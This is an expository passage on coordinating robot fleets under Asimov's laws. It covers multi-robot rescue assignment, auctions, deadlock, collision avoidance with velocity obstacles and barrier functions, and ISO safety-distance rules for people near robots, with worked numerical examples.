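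This was enough to reproduce the ranking of the laws. Without an order, the robot avoided the dangerous place. When the proxy human stood still and ordered the robot to go there, every option scored the same for the proxy human, so the software did not intervene and the robot obeyed. When the proxy human walked towards danger, the robot intercepted it first and then carried out any order to go elsewhere.

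The conditions favoured the rescuer. Vicon again supplied the positions, and the rescuer walked at about 8 centimetres per second while the proxy human walked at 3, which is slower than people move in a warehouse.

The indecision also recurred in Winfield (2018), *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, when a humanoid robot with the same code faced two proxy humans heading for danger. In three of five trials, it set off towards one and then switched to the other. Winfield called it "pathologically indecisive".

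### When every robot gets the alarm

When all the robots in a fleet learn of a danger, the inaction clause applies to every one of them, and each robot's action depends on what its engine predicts about the others. The Bristol group did not test its rule with several rescuers, but the rule is simple enough to work out the result.

Suppose robots A and B both get a report that a woman is walking towards a hole, and each robot's engine predicts that the other robot will keep moving in a straight line. Neither engine predicts that the other robot will rescue her, so both robots go. They might collide or block her way out. The e-puck method of rescue adds another risk because it makes the person turn away from the robot. A second robot coming from the other side could turn her back towards the hole.

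A more accurate engine can make things worse. Suppose each engine predicts that the other robot will obey the inaction clause. In A's simulation, the woman is safe whatever A does, because B will save her. The first part of the rule applies, and A carries on delivering crates. B's engine gets the same result about A, so neither robot goes. Half a second later, each engine detects that the other robot hasn't moved, and both robots set off. At the next update, each engine predicts that the other robot will save her, and both robots may stop again. Psychologists call the human version of this the bystander effect.

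Winfield observed a mild form of this problem when two robots with consequence engines approached each other head-on. Each engine predicted that the other robot would keep going straight. In four of five runs the robots passed without trouble, usually because one turned first. In the fifth, both turned into each other's path at the same time and did a brief "dance" before getting past. The delay did no harm in an empty corridor, but a rescuer may not have time for it.

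Clarke advised breaking deadlocks by choosing at random if necessary. That works for one robot with two options, but when several robots choose separately, it can still happen that none of them goes to help or that too many do. If each of two robots goes with probability one half, nobody goes a quarter of the time and both go another quarter. With ten robots that each go with probability one tenth, nobody goes about 35% of the time.

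A better approach is a fixed rule that sends the nearest robot, or the one with the lower serial number if two are equally near. If every robot has the same positions in its record, this rule sends exactly one robot when one person is in danger. It can fail when two people are in danger.

### Two robots and two people

Suppose two people, P and Q, will each reach a hazard in 4 seconds. Robot A needs 2 seconds to reach P and 3 seconds to reach Q. Robot B needs 2.5 seconds to reach P and 5 seconds to reach Q. Each robot has time to help only one person.

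Both robots are nearer to P than to Q. If each goes to the nearest person, they both go to P, and nobody helps Q. If A claims P first and B respects the claim, B turns to Q and arrives a second too late. The four possible combinations are:

| A goes to | B goes to | Who is saved |
|---|---|---|
| P | P | P only |
| P | Q | P only |
| Q | Q | Q only |
| Q | P | Both |

To save both people, A has to go to Q instead of the person it could reach sooner, and its only reason to do so is that B can't reach Q in time. Sharing positions gives both robots all four travel times, but if each still goes to the person it can reach soonest, neither helps Q. The robots need a joint action, a single choice that determines what every robot in the group does.

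The robots could each calculate the best joint action separately. If both run the same program on the same data, both will conclude that A should go to Q and B to P, without having to exchange answers. But copies of a shared world model can differ. Suppose B's copy is slightly out of date and puts A 4.2 seconds from Q instead of 3. B then calculates that neither robot can save Q and that A, as the nearer robot, should save P, so B stays out of the way. A has the correct figures, so it leaves P to B and goes to Q. Neither robot goes to P, although B could have reached him in 2.5 seconds.

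It is therefore safer for one program to choose the plan and send it to every robot. Because messages can be lost, the robots can't have common knowledge of the plan, so each also needs a sensible default. For example, a robot with no assignment could go to the nearest person it can reach in time. In the outdated copy example, that default would send B to P and save both people.

### Central solvers and auctions

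A fleet manager can choose the joint action by solving an assignment problem. It makes a table of travel times, with a row for each robot and a column for each person, and looks for the best way to match robots with people. Trying every combination soon becomes slow, since ten robots and ten people can be matched one to one in 3,628,800 ways. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best match without trying them all.

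The designer still has to define "best". A rescue program should maximise the number of people reached in time, and use travel time only to break ties. Minimising total travel time gives the right answer for A and B, because A to Q and B to P takes 5.5 seconds altogether and A to P and B to Q takes 7, but it can fail with other robots. Suppose robot C is 1 second from P and 3.9 seconds from Q, while robot D is 3.8 seconds from P and 4.5 from Q. Sending C to P and D to Q gives the shortest total, also 5.5 seconds, but D arrives too late. Sending C to Q and D to P takes 7.7 seconds altogether and saves both people.

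When the robots can't save everyone, the program also has to choose whom not to save. Winfield's team could postpone that question, but a solver always returns some answer, even if it only picks the first person in the table.

A solver needs a working connection and a fleet manager that has data on people and hazards. The state messages that VDA 5050 requires don't report people. An auction needs less data in one place, because each robot works out its own travel time and sends it as a bid. One program, which can run on any of the robots, collects the bids and gives each task to the robot with the best bid.

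*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes an auction that ran in a real office. The system, called the Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant called Friday. When the group needed someone to give a talk, the assistants bid for their users, entering separately whether each user was able and willing to do it. People could watch the auction and intervene. One of the harder decisions for the software was when to close the auction, since more bids might still come in.

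A simple auction can still send the wrong robot to each person. If the program auctions P first, A wins with a bid of 2 seconds against B's 2.5, and B is left with Q, whom it cannot reach in time. If the program auctions Q first, A wins with 3 seconds against B's 5, B goes to P, and both people live. One remedy is to start with the person whom the fewest robots can reach in time, in this case Q.

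Another option is to let the robots bid against each other, as in a method Dimitri Bertsekas developed in 1979. Suppose a rescue in time is worth 1 point and a late one is worth 0. P is worth 1 point to B and Q is worth nothing, so B will bid up to 1 point for P. P and Q are worth the same to A, so A switches to Q as soon as the bid for P is higher. A ends up with Q and B with P, whichever person comes first.

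Any method has to finish quickly. A needs 3 of the 4 seconds to reach Q, which leaves 1 second to detect the danger, choose a plan and send it out. On the simulated 5G link that Wagner and colleagues measured, messages took at most 40 milliseconds, so an announcement, a bid and an award would take about 120 milliseconds if none got lost. The humanoids' software ran only once a second, so the delay before its next update could use up the whole second.

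### Holding to a decision

Even if robots choose well at first, they may save no one if they keep changing which person they go to help. For example, a robot might be midway between two people, 2 seconds from each, when both are 2.5 seconds from reaching a hazard. If it drives towards one person for half a second and then turns round, it needs another 2.5 seconds to reach the other and arrives half a second too late. By then the first person has reached the hazard too. The robot can still save the first person by turning back again, but only within a quarter of a second.

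A robot should therefore keep its target unless switching would clearly save more people. This matters even more in a group, because the other robots have planned around its choice. If A drops Q to go to P, B has to change its plan too, and B can't reach Q in time. Scerri and colleagues made a similar point about software that passes a decision back and forth between a program and a person. They argued that one larger change of plan, worked out in advance, can disrupt a team less than repeated small ones.

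But a robot that never changed its plan would be dangerous too. In some of Winfield's humanoid experiments, the rescuer called out "danger!", and if the proxy human replied "ok, understood", the rescuer no longer intervened. In 1991, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed a more general test for when a team member should drop a shared goal. The member keeps to the goal until it finds that the team has achieved it, can't achieve it or no longer has a reason to. It must then try to make sure that the others learn this.

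A robot that breaks down may send no such message, so its claim on a person should expire unless it keeps reporting progress. Another robot can then take over. The time limit is hard to set. In the example, B has 1.5 seconds to spare for P, so a claim that lasts 2 seconds would expire too late for B to help.

### The laws in teams of people and programs

In the early 2000s, Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California studied how Asimov's laws could apply to teams. The group worked mostly with software assistants and simulations, where "harm" could mean a wrongly cancelled meeting. But it addressed the problem that a team member often has to act without being sure of the facts, which the Bristol trials had left out.

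In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) used a Markov decision process, a standard tool for decisions under uncertainty. The designer lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each possible next situation, and a reward for each result. The program then calculates which actions have the highest expected reward.

A program that maximises expected reward will accept a small chance of serious harm if the likely benefit is large enough. Suppose that cancelling a meeting has a 99% chance of gaining 10 points and a 1% chance of losing 500. The expected result is a gain of 4.9 points, so the program cancels the meeting.

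Pynadath and Tambe let people add four types of safety constraint, which forbid or require certain behaviour whatever the reward. For example, a user could forbid the program to cancel a particular meeting, and it would then never do so, however many points it would gain. These constraints are fairly similar to Asimov's First Law, which forbids robots to injure people and requires them to act when inaction would allow people to come to harm. Pynadath and Tambe proved that their algorithm enforces the constraints correctly, but this guarantee is only as reliable as the program's list of situations and its information about which one it is in.

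Scerri and colleagues give more detail about the Electric Elves, which the group used for more than six months. The assistants made thousands of decisions about when to act alone and when to ask, and the researchers judged the decisions consistently sensible. An earlier version, in which an assistant either acted alone or handed over the decision and waited, "failed dramatically". A user who didn't reply could hold up everyone else due at a meeting. In the later version, an assistant could ask the user, tell the others that the meeting would start late, and then decide by itself if no answer came.

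Telling the others to wait doesn't postpone the deadline in a rescue, but a robot can sometimes postpone it by an action such as stopping a conveyor belt or shouting a warning. This gives a person or the fleet manager more time to choose a plan, and it does little harm if the alarm is false.

Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues (2006), in *Asimovian Multiagents*, applied the first two laws to mixed teams of people and programs after such teams had failed in unexpected ways. They identified three difficulties: Asimov wrote the laws for one robot and one person, "harm" needs a concrete definition in each system, and neither people nor programs have perfect information. They focused mainly on the last, arguing that a program must detect when it is too uncertain to apply the laws and resolve the uncertainty before continuing.

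They illustrated this with two systems that the group was apparently already building, and applied the laws differently in each. One was DEFACTO, a simulator that trains fire commanders to direct teams of fire engines, and the other was a set of software assistants for office work. In DEFACTO-style simulations, each fire engine has only local information, so neither the engine nor the commander necessarily knows how an order will affect the whole team.

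This complicates the Second Law. In the example of P and Q, suppose a supervisor shouts at A to save P. The order looks harmless and even admirable to A. But B would have saved P anyway, so if A obeys, Q dies. The order conflicts with the First Law only if A takes the whole team into account. A robot that has this information should refuse, and the supervisor will probably think it has malfunctioned.

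No published test since 2025 appears to have made several physical robots decide which of them would help each person in danger under a rule like the inaction clause. Tests with many rescuers mostly take place in simulators such as RoboCup Rescue, to which researchers have added rescue robots and drones for evacuations after earthquakes and fires. These simulations test coordination rather than Asimov's laws. Direct attempts to program the First Law have tended to use one rescuer. For example, *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, by Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, simulates one robot and one accident-prone human. The closest physical test with two consequence engines is still Winfield's experiment with a pair of robots in a corridor, where nobody needed rescuing.

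### Robots with different owners

Joint action is easiest to arrange when one company owns all the robots, but a hospital might have delivery robots from one company, cleaning robots from another and a visitor's own machine. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) describes how ownership changes the problem for driverless cars. A fleet's owner has a reason to share out parking spaces or passengers among its cars, while privately owned cars compete for them. Even competing cars cooperate when merging onto a motorway, because all their owners want to avoid a crash.

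In a rescue, as in merging, the owners want the same result, since none wants a person to die, but their robots can still follow incompatible rules. Suppose robot A's maker programmed it to go to the nearest person, and robot B's maker programmed it to follow the best joint plan. B correctly calculates that it should go to person P and A should go to person Q. But P is nearest to A, so A also goes to P, and nobody helps Q.

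Two robots from different makers can fail to help two people in danger even if both makers use the best joint plan. Suppose each robot could reach either person in time. Two plans would then get help to both people, and if the makers break the tie differently, both robots may go to the same person. Which tie-break the makers use hardly matters as long as they all use the same one, just as a country can choose either side of the road to drive on.

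Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied this kind of advance agreement. Their "social laws" are rules that designers set so that programs by different programmers can work in the same place. They analysed mobile robots, among other areas. For rescues, such a law could specify how to calculate travel times, how long a claim lasts and which robot wins a tie, but it would work only if every maker adopted it.

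Robots could negotiate whatever their makers have not agreed in advance. Rose, Huhns and colleagues designed software agents that follow societal laws modelled on Asimov's and judge proposals in a negotiation by their expected utility, the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. But owners can assign different values to the same result. If one company counts a broken robot as a large loss and another counts it as almost none, the second company's robots will do most of the dangerous rescues.

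Bids are also hard to check when the robots belong to different companies. A company that has to pay for damaged robots, or that fears a lawsuit if a rescue goes wrong, could add two seconds to every travel time its robots report. In the example, if B reports that it needs 4.5 seconds to reach P instead of 2.5, the other robots will calculate that only A can save anyone. Asimov's First Law would forbid B to withhold help in this way, but the company that writes B's software isn't bound by it. A building owner could compare each robot's reported times with how fast it normally drives, and refuse entry to companies whose robots always report longer times in an emergency.

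## How do networked robots avoid hitting one another?

Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a hospital corridor. Under Asimov's Third Law, each robot must protect itself, which it could do by stopping, backing up or swerving to either side. The law doesn't specify which robot should move or require either one to avoid damaging the other. The Second Law doesn't determine which should move either, because each robot has an order to deliver something and the laws don't rank orders given to different robots.

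Giving both robots the same rule can make things worse. If the rule is to swerve towards the wider side of the corridor, both pick the same side and meet again. If the rule is to wait until the way is clear, both wait forever. "Always keep left" works when two robots meet head-on, because each robot's left is on a different side of the corridor, but it can fail in a crowd. *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports a simulation in which an obstacle moved along to the left of two robots. The rule kept steering them left, the obstacle kept repelling them, and they never reached their destinations.

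Those two robots were safe but useless. Mariani and colleagues distinguish safety, which means that something bad never happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually happens. A fleet that never leaves its chargers is safe but lacks liveness. Many failures of liveness are deadlocks, in which no robot moves because each is waiting for another.

### How much room two robots need

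Suppose the two robots approach each other at 2 metres per second and can each brake at 2 metres per second squared. A robot needs *v*²/2*a* to stop, where *v* is its speed and *a* its braking rate. That is 1 metre each, or 2 metres for the pair. Until they start braking, the gap between them shrinks by 4 metres every second. If they react after *t* seconds, they need a gap of

4*t* + 2 metres.

The robots need a gap of 2.4 metres to stop in time if the delay is 0.1 seconds, and 4.0 metres if it is 0.5 seconds. The delay includes the age of the message, the time the software takes to respond, and the time the brakes take to engage. These gaps leave the robots with their bumpers touching when they stop, so a designer would add a margin.

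Slowing down helps a great deal. At 1 metre per second each, with the longer delay, they need only 1.5 metres.

The calculation assumes that both robots brake. If only one does, and there is no room to pass, no gap is large enough, because the moving robot will eventually hit the stopped one. A robot in a narrow corridor therefore can't guarantee its own survival, even if it follows the Third Law faithfully.

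### Reciprocal avoidance

In 1998, Paolo Fiorini and Zvi Shiller described the "velocity obstacle", the set of velocities that would take a robot into a moving object. A robot that picks a velocity outside the set will miss the object, as long as the object holds its course. If the object is another robot with the same software, each robot makes the whole change needed to avoid the crash, so together they change twice as much as necessary. At the next update, each robot calculates that its original course is now safe and returns to it, which puts them back on a collision course.

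Reciprocal collision avoidance fixes this by giving each robot half of the work. Jur van den Berg, Stephen Guy, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha published the best-known version in 2011. For robots A and B, it works like this:

1. Each robot obtains the other's position, velocity and radius.
2. It subtracts B's velocity from A's to get their relative velocity, and checks whether this would make them touch within a set time, say five seconds.
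3. If so, it finds *u*, the smallest change in relative velocity that would make them just miss.
4. A makes half of that change, and B makes the other half in the opposite direction.

More exactly, A may choose any new velocity *v* that satisfies

(*v* − (*a* + *u*/2)) · *n* ≥ 0.

Here *a* is A's current velocity, and *n* is an arrow of length 1 that points the same way as *u*. The dot product measures how far *v* lies beyond *a* + *u*/2 in that direction. The permitted velocities fill one side of a straight line, so this is called a half-plane condition. B's condition is the same, but with its own velocity and with *u* and *n* reversed. If both robots meet their conditions, their relative velocity changes by at least the length of *u* in the direction of *n*, which is enough to avoid a collision.

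For example, take two robots with a radius of half a metre whose centres are 10 metres apart, approaching head-on at 2 metres per second each. The smallest change in their relative velocity that prevents a collision is 0.4 metres per second, almost directly sideways, so each robot contributes 0.2. In the roughly 2.5 seconds before they would have met, each moves half a metre to the side, and they just miss.

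When two robots meet exactly head-on, they can avoid each other with an equally small change to the left or right. Both must choose their own left, or both their own right. Small measurement errors might make them choose differently, so the designer should set a convention in advance.

A robot with several neighbours has one half-plane of allowed velocities for each, and it picks the velocity closest to its planned one that lies in all of them. It needs to know only its neighbours' positions, velocities and sizes, which it can get by radio or from its own sensors. It also has to assume that its neighbours follow the same rule, and this assumption is wrong for people in the corridor.

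Robots that meet these conditions won't collide within the chosen time if their measurements are right and they can change velocity instantly. In a dense crowd, the half-planes may have no velocity in common. The software then usually picks the velocity that breaks the conditions least, and the robots may collide.

Deadlock is common at narrow doorways. If two robots arrive from opposite sides, neither can go around the other, and the permitted velocity closest to each robot's plan is zero. Backing up is even further from each robot's plan than stopping, so a route planner or a priority rule must send one of them back.

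### Barrier functions

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, objected that velocity-obstacle methods assume constant velocities and unlimited acceleration. They built braking into the safety condition instead, using a barrier function, a formula that stays at or above zero as long as a robot can still avoid a collision. For a pair of robots it is

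*h* = √(2(*α*₁ + *α*₂)(*d* − *D*)) − *c*.

- *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the highest rates at which the two robots can brake.
- *d* is the distance between their centres, and *D* is the smallest distance the designer allows. *D* has to cover the robots' own size.
- *c* is the closing speed, the rate at which *d* is shrinking. It equals −(Δ*p* · Δ*v*)/*d*, where Δ*p* and Δ*v* are the differences between the robots' positions and between their velocities. Sideways motion therefore doesn't count.

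The square root is the highest closing speed from which the robots can still brake in time, so *h* is how far their actual closing speed is below that limit. For the pair in the corridor, a gap of 2.4 metres gives an *h* of √19.2 − 4, or about 0.4. At 2 metres *h* is zero, and both robots must brake as hard as they can.

To keep *h* from falling below zero, the controller permits only accelerations that satisfy

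d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*³,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and *γ* is a positive number that the designer picks. When the robots have plenty of speed to spare, *h* may fall quickly. Near zero it may hardly fall at all.

Each robot's ordinary controller can ignore the barrier condition and propose an acceleration *û* that would take the robot to its goal. The safety controller then finds the accelerations *u* that minimize the sum of ‖*u* − *û*‖² over all the robots while satisfying the barrier condition for every pair. If the proposed accelerations are already safe, the robots follow them exactly. Otherwise, they make the smallest correction that keeps them safe. The calculation is fast because the barrier condition is linear in the accelerations.

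One computer can calculate safe movements for the whole group, or each robot can calculate its own using the positions, velocities and braking limits of its neighbours. Wang and colleagues found that the central calculation took 12 milliseconds per update for 20 robots and 238 milliseconds for 100. The separate calculation took about 8 milliseconds for 100 robots, but robots using it had to start avoiding each other earlier and took longer to get through a crowd.

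If the robots start in a safe state and all satisfy the condition, they are guaranteed never to come closer than *D* to one another. This guarantee requires accurate, current measurements and robots that can accelerate as commanded. It also requires a solution to exist, which may not be the case when a robot has many neighbours and the conditions conflict. Wang and colleagues therefore added an emergency mode in which a robot with no solution brakes to a standstill. To ensure there was always room to stop, they had to use a more cautious barrier function. In a simulation with two robots, this function overrode the ordinary controllers for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the standard one.

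In tests of a collision-avoidance controller, 20 simulated robots swapped places across a circle without colliding, and so did eight real ones in a small arena. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that lets outside researchers run their own programs on its robots over the internet. The laboratory uses the same kind of controller to keep those programs from causing crashes.

The controller can still produce a deadlock. When two robots stop nose to nose, their ordinary controllers command them to drive forward, and the smallest safe correction is to stand still. Wang and colleagues break this deadlock by adding a small leftward push to each robot's planned motion. If a robot is stuck between two neighbours, the software loosens the condition for the left one and tightens it for the right one. All the robots use the same side, so they circle clockwise around each other and separate.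 Random pushes could leave them still blocking each other. If no movement is safe, the robot waits. Even without deadlock, robots can keep moving without reaching their destinations.

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, criticised the emergency braking because it can itself cause deadlock. Their central controller is designed for robots whose paths cross. It gives each robot in a pair a number, and the robot with the lower number tends to yield. They proved that the robots can't all come to rest before the crossing if each robot's ordinary controller commands it to move off from a standstill and one robot has precedence over every other. That robot then starts moving, which ends the standstill.

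The proof covers any number of robots, but the simulations had only two. When the robot with precedence broke down 10 metres before the crossing, the other went first, whereas a fixed crossing order would have left it waiting. When the breakdown happened inside the crossing, the other robot stopped safely at the edge but was stuck there until somebody could move the broken one.

### Reserving space and time

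A fleet manager can also prevent conflicts by giving the robots a timetable. It divides the floor into cells and the day into short steps, then books a cell for each robot at each step. Two robots may never have the same cell in the same step. They also may not swap neighbouring cells between one step and the next, because they would collide on the way.

The simplest planner handles one robot at a time and fits each new route around those already booked. This can fail even when a plan exists. Suppose a corridor has five cells in a row, with a passing bay beside cell 2. Robot A must get from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot B from cell 5 to cell 1. If the planner books A first, A's route goes straight down the corridor, and B can't reach the bay before A blocks its way. If it books B first, A can wait in the bay until B has passed.

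Conflict-based search, which Guni Sharon and colleagues published in 2012, is more thorough. It finds the best route for each robot alone, looks for the first clash, and then considers both plans in which one robot avoids it and plans in which the other does. This finds the best overall plan if one exists, but the number of possibilities grows very quickly in a crowded building.

The planner needs a map and every robot's position and destination, and it has to send each robot its bookings. If it finds a complete plan and the robots keep to it, they all arrive without colliding. Keeping to the plan is the difficult part, because wheels slip and loading takes longer than expected. A late robot could still be in a cell booked for another robot.

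Robots are safer when they keep the planned order and ignore the planned times. A robot then enters a cell only after the previous robot has reported leaving it, so a late robot or a lost message makes others wait. A fleet manager that follows VDA 5050 can do this by releasing each robot's route piece by piece.

Robots can deadlock if the fleet manager reserves their paths a piece at a time. Suppose four robots are driving around a block of shelves, and each needs the cell that the next one occupies. None can move until another does. The fleet manager can prevent this by reserving each robot's complete path through the area before it enters, or by refusing any booking that would complete a circle of waiting robots. If a breakdown creates a circle anyway, one robot has to back out, which it can do only if the cell behind it is empty.

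Reservations can also be unfair without deadlock. In heavy traffic, a planner that always books the most urgent robots first may never find a slot for the least urgent one. Mariani and colleagues require that every vehicle at an intersection eventually gets its turn.

### Late messages, learned controllers and large groups

All three methods work worse with old information. The barrier function has no term for message age, so the robots in the corridor could receive a report of a 4-metre gap and calculate that they had 1.7 metres per second to spare. If the report is half a second old, the real gap is 2 metres and they have nothing to spare. A robot can correct for this by using the time stamp to estimate how much closer the other robot may have come.

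Tajbakhsh, Saravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Delay-Aware Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, studied robots that agree on a plan by repeatedly exchanging proposals. When a message arrives late, its sender may already have changed the proposal. The standard method gives old and new messages equal weight, so it adjusts the plan to resolve differences caused only by the delay, and these errors build up over later rounds. The researchers' version gives old messages less weight. They concluded that performance depends on whether the software takes account of message age, not on how long or how frequent the delays are. This conclusion concerns planning, and robots that plan well still need 4 metres to stop if they react after half a second.

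Delay also limits robots with learned controllers, which engineers train in simulation instead of programming by hand. *Learning Multi-Agent Local Collision-Avoidance for Collaborative Carrying tasks with Coupled Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) describes two four-legged robots that carry an object together, controlled by a separate computer. Sending the computer a map of the surroundings took 25 milliseconds, its decision cycle added 50, and sending the commands back took another 25. In those 100 milliseconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 10 centimetres. The researchers had chosen 10 centimetres as the safety distance, so they took 1 metre per second as the top speed, then lowered it to 0.8 to allow for occasional longer delays. Their calculation leaves out braking distance.

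In the 2026 warehouse simulation of communication loss, up to 100 robots with learned controllers and a safety filter had no collisions. This is still the most encouraging recent result for large groups, but it only supports using the two together, since the learned controller might have caused crashes without the filter.

Physical tests are much smaller. In *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function*, four small wheeled robots swapped places without a collision, and three more avoided a fourth that did not try to avoid them. *Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination* (2026) describes tests in an office building, where robots that communicated over Wi-Fi met head-on in hallways and at intersections. Their top speed was 0.7 metres per second. If they could brake as hard as the robots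 in the corridor example, two of them would need less than a metre to stop, even with a delay of half a second.

Such tests can show that a method works, but not that collisions are rare. Even 100 runs without a collision would be consistent with a true collision rate of almost 3%, and a busy warehouse might have thousands of encounters a day.

### Who should give way?

Some robots can't do half the work of avoiding a collision, so Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, divided it according to how hard each robot can accelerate or brake. Robot 1's share is *α*₁/(*α*₁ + *α*₂), where *α* is each robot's maximum acceleration or braking. If a light robot can brake at 3 metres per second squared and a loaded forklift at 1, the light robot does three quarters of the braking. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions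 for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) also accounts for how far each robot would have to depart from its planned motion, and gives more of the work to the robot whose motion would be disrupted least.

These are sensible engineering rules, but they also affect whose deliveries are late. If one company's robots are nimble and another's are clumsy, the nimble robots will keep making detours to avoid the clumsy ones, so a company could gain by buying clumsy robots.

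Other researchers treat each robot's share of the avoiding as something to choose. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) defines a robot's responsibility as its willingness to depart from what it would otherwise do in order to avoid a collision. *Temperament Engineering* (Hunt, 2026) proposes an "aggressiveness" setting from 0 to 1. A robot with a high setting claims the right of way, while one with a low setting does more of the avoiding. Hunt suggests mixing settings within a swarm.

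The robots' shares of the avoiding must add up to at least the whole change in velocity needed to prevent a collision. Suppose two owners each set their robots to do 30% of it. In the head-on example for reciprocal avoidance, the robots need a total change of 0.4 metres per second, but each would change its velocity by only 0.12, for a total of 0.24. Later updates might make up the difference, but the method would no longer guarantee that the robots avoid each other. Robots with different owners therefore need a common rule for dividing the avoiding, or at least a default of half each that no owner can lower alone.

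The hardest choice is whether to let a robot's cargo or mission affect its right of way. Most people would let a robot carrying blood for surgery pass one carrying laundry. The inaction clause in Asimov's First Law could justify this if a delay might kill a patient, but the laws provide no way to rank two urgent missions.

In *FACA*, Singh and Chandra (2025) let robots negotiate priority by exchanging messages written by a language model. In their example, one robot is taking an unstable patient to hospital while another is taking a ventilator there. The patient is 3.1 kilometres away and the ventilator 5.8, so the robot carrying the ventilator yields. Distance is a poor reason for this choice. Priority should depend on which mission would suffer more from a few seconds' delay, and someone waiting for the ventilator might be worse off than the patient.

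Singh and Chandra simulated groups of four and eight robots, with 100 runs per scenario. With negotiation, the robots always reached their goals in order of their final priorities, and without it they never did. The researchers reported the distances between robots but no collision rate. At a narrow gap, the average closest distance was about 17 centimetres with four robots. The model treats robots as points, so two real robots wider than 17 centimetres would have hit each other at that distance. The researchers suggest adding barrier functions as a future improvement.

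Their method also assumes that robots report their missions honestly. If robots that claim to be on urgent missions get the right of way, every owner has a reason to label every delivery urgent. A hospital could avoid this by assigning the priorities itself.

Priority should affect only the order in which robots go, never whether they keep a safe distance, no matter who assigns it. Rostomyan and colleagues separate the two by treating yielding as a preference and safety as a constraint. Their solver can violate the constraint slightly, so they enlarge the safety margin. A robot carrying blood then gets through the crossing sooner, but it can't do so by forcing a collision.

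Under a strict ranking, the laundry robot would wait for as long as more urgent robots kept arriving. The usual remedy is to raise a robot's priority as it waits. In a busy hospital, the laundry robot would eventually outrank a robot carrying blood unless someone capped its priority, and with a cap it might again wait indefinitely.

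## How are people near several robots kept safe?

Robots near people have to do all the work of avoiding a collision. Two robots can share that work because each can report where it is going, but a woman walking down the aisle sends no such reports. She may stop to read a label, turn round or step backwards out of a gap between the shelves, and the robots have no data about it until a sensor detects her. She also hasn't agreed to share the work. Software that relied on her to jump aside would in effect be giving her an order, which reverses the Second Law's requirement that robots obey people.

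Nobody can promise that robots will never hit a person near them. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes a concept from the roboticists Fraichard and Asama, the "inevitable collision state", in which a robot will hit something whatever it does next. A robot can check that its planned path avoids such states, but even perfect sensors don't guarantee success around unpredictable pedestrians, because someone can always run out in front of a robot that no longer has room to stop. Engineers therefore promise less than the First Law requires. They promise either that the robot will stop before it touches a person who approaches at no more than a stated speed, or that any contact will stay below a stated force and pressure.

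### Turning "do not injure" into numbers

Goodall points out that the First Law, read literally, would forbid a car to brake hard, because braking can give the passengers whiplash. The car might even refuse to leave the driveway, since traffic always carries some risk. A usable rule needs degrees of harm. To compare a car's possible paths, Goodall suggests multiplying the severity of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

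*f*(*X*) = Σ *s*(*x*) P(*x* | *X*).

Here *X* is the set of outcomes *x* that one path could lead to, *s* is severity and P is probability. Severity is awkward to measure because somebody has to put a broken arm and a dented door on the same scale. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reproduces a US military scale that does this. Its worst category, "catastrophic", includes a death or a loss of at least $10 million. An injury that makes someone miss a day of work is "marginal".

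A scale like this helps people decide which hazards to fix before they switch the robots on. It is less useful in the half second after someone steps into the aisle. In that moment, engineers rely on distance, speed, force and pressure, which a machine can measure or control.

Industrial standards protect people near robots in two main ways. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away to stop before contact. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces the contact limits to tables of pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body, so "harm" here roughly means pain. The tables have separate limits for a knock, after which the body part can recoil, and for clamping, when it can't. Pressure needs its own limit because a sharp corner hurts more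 than a flat panel at the same force. Designers can reduce pressure by rounding edges and adding padding.

A limit on force also sets a limit on speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) treats the body region as a spring. Compressing a spring of stiffness *k* until it pushes back with force *F* takes an energy of *F*²/2*k*, and the robot must not deliver more than that. The highest permitted speed is therefore

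*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), with *μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ),

where *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ are the effective masses of the robot and the body region. Take a force limit of 200 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a body mass of 40 kilograms, which are illustrative figures. A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms could touch the person at 0.45 metres per second. A 200-kilogram mobile robot would have to crawl at 0.22. Fast or heavy robots usually do better to keep their distance.

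### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap between robot and person that lets the robot stop before contact. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as a sum, which Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out term by term:

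*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*ᵣ.

- *S*ₚ is the protective separation distance.
- *S*ₕ is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and brakes.
- *S*ᵣ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- *S*ₛ is how far it moves while braking.
- *C* is the intrusion distance, meaning how far part of a body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- *Z*d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
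- *Z*ᵣ is the possible error in the robot's own position.

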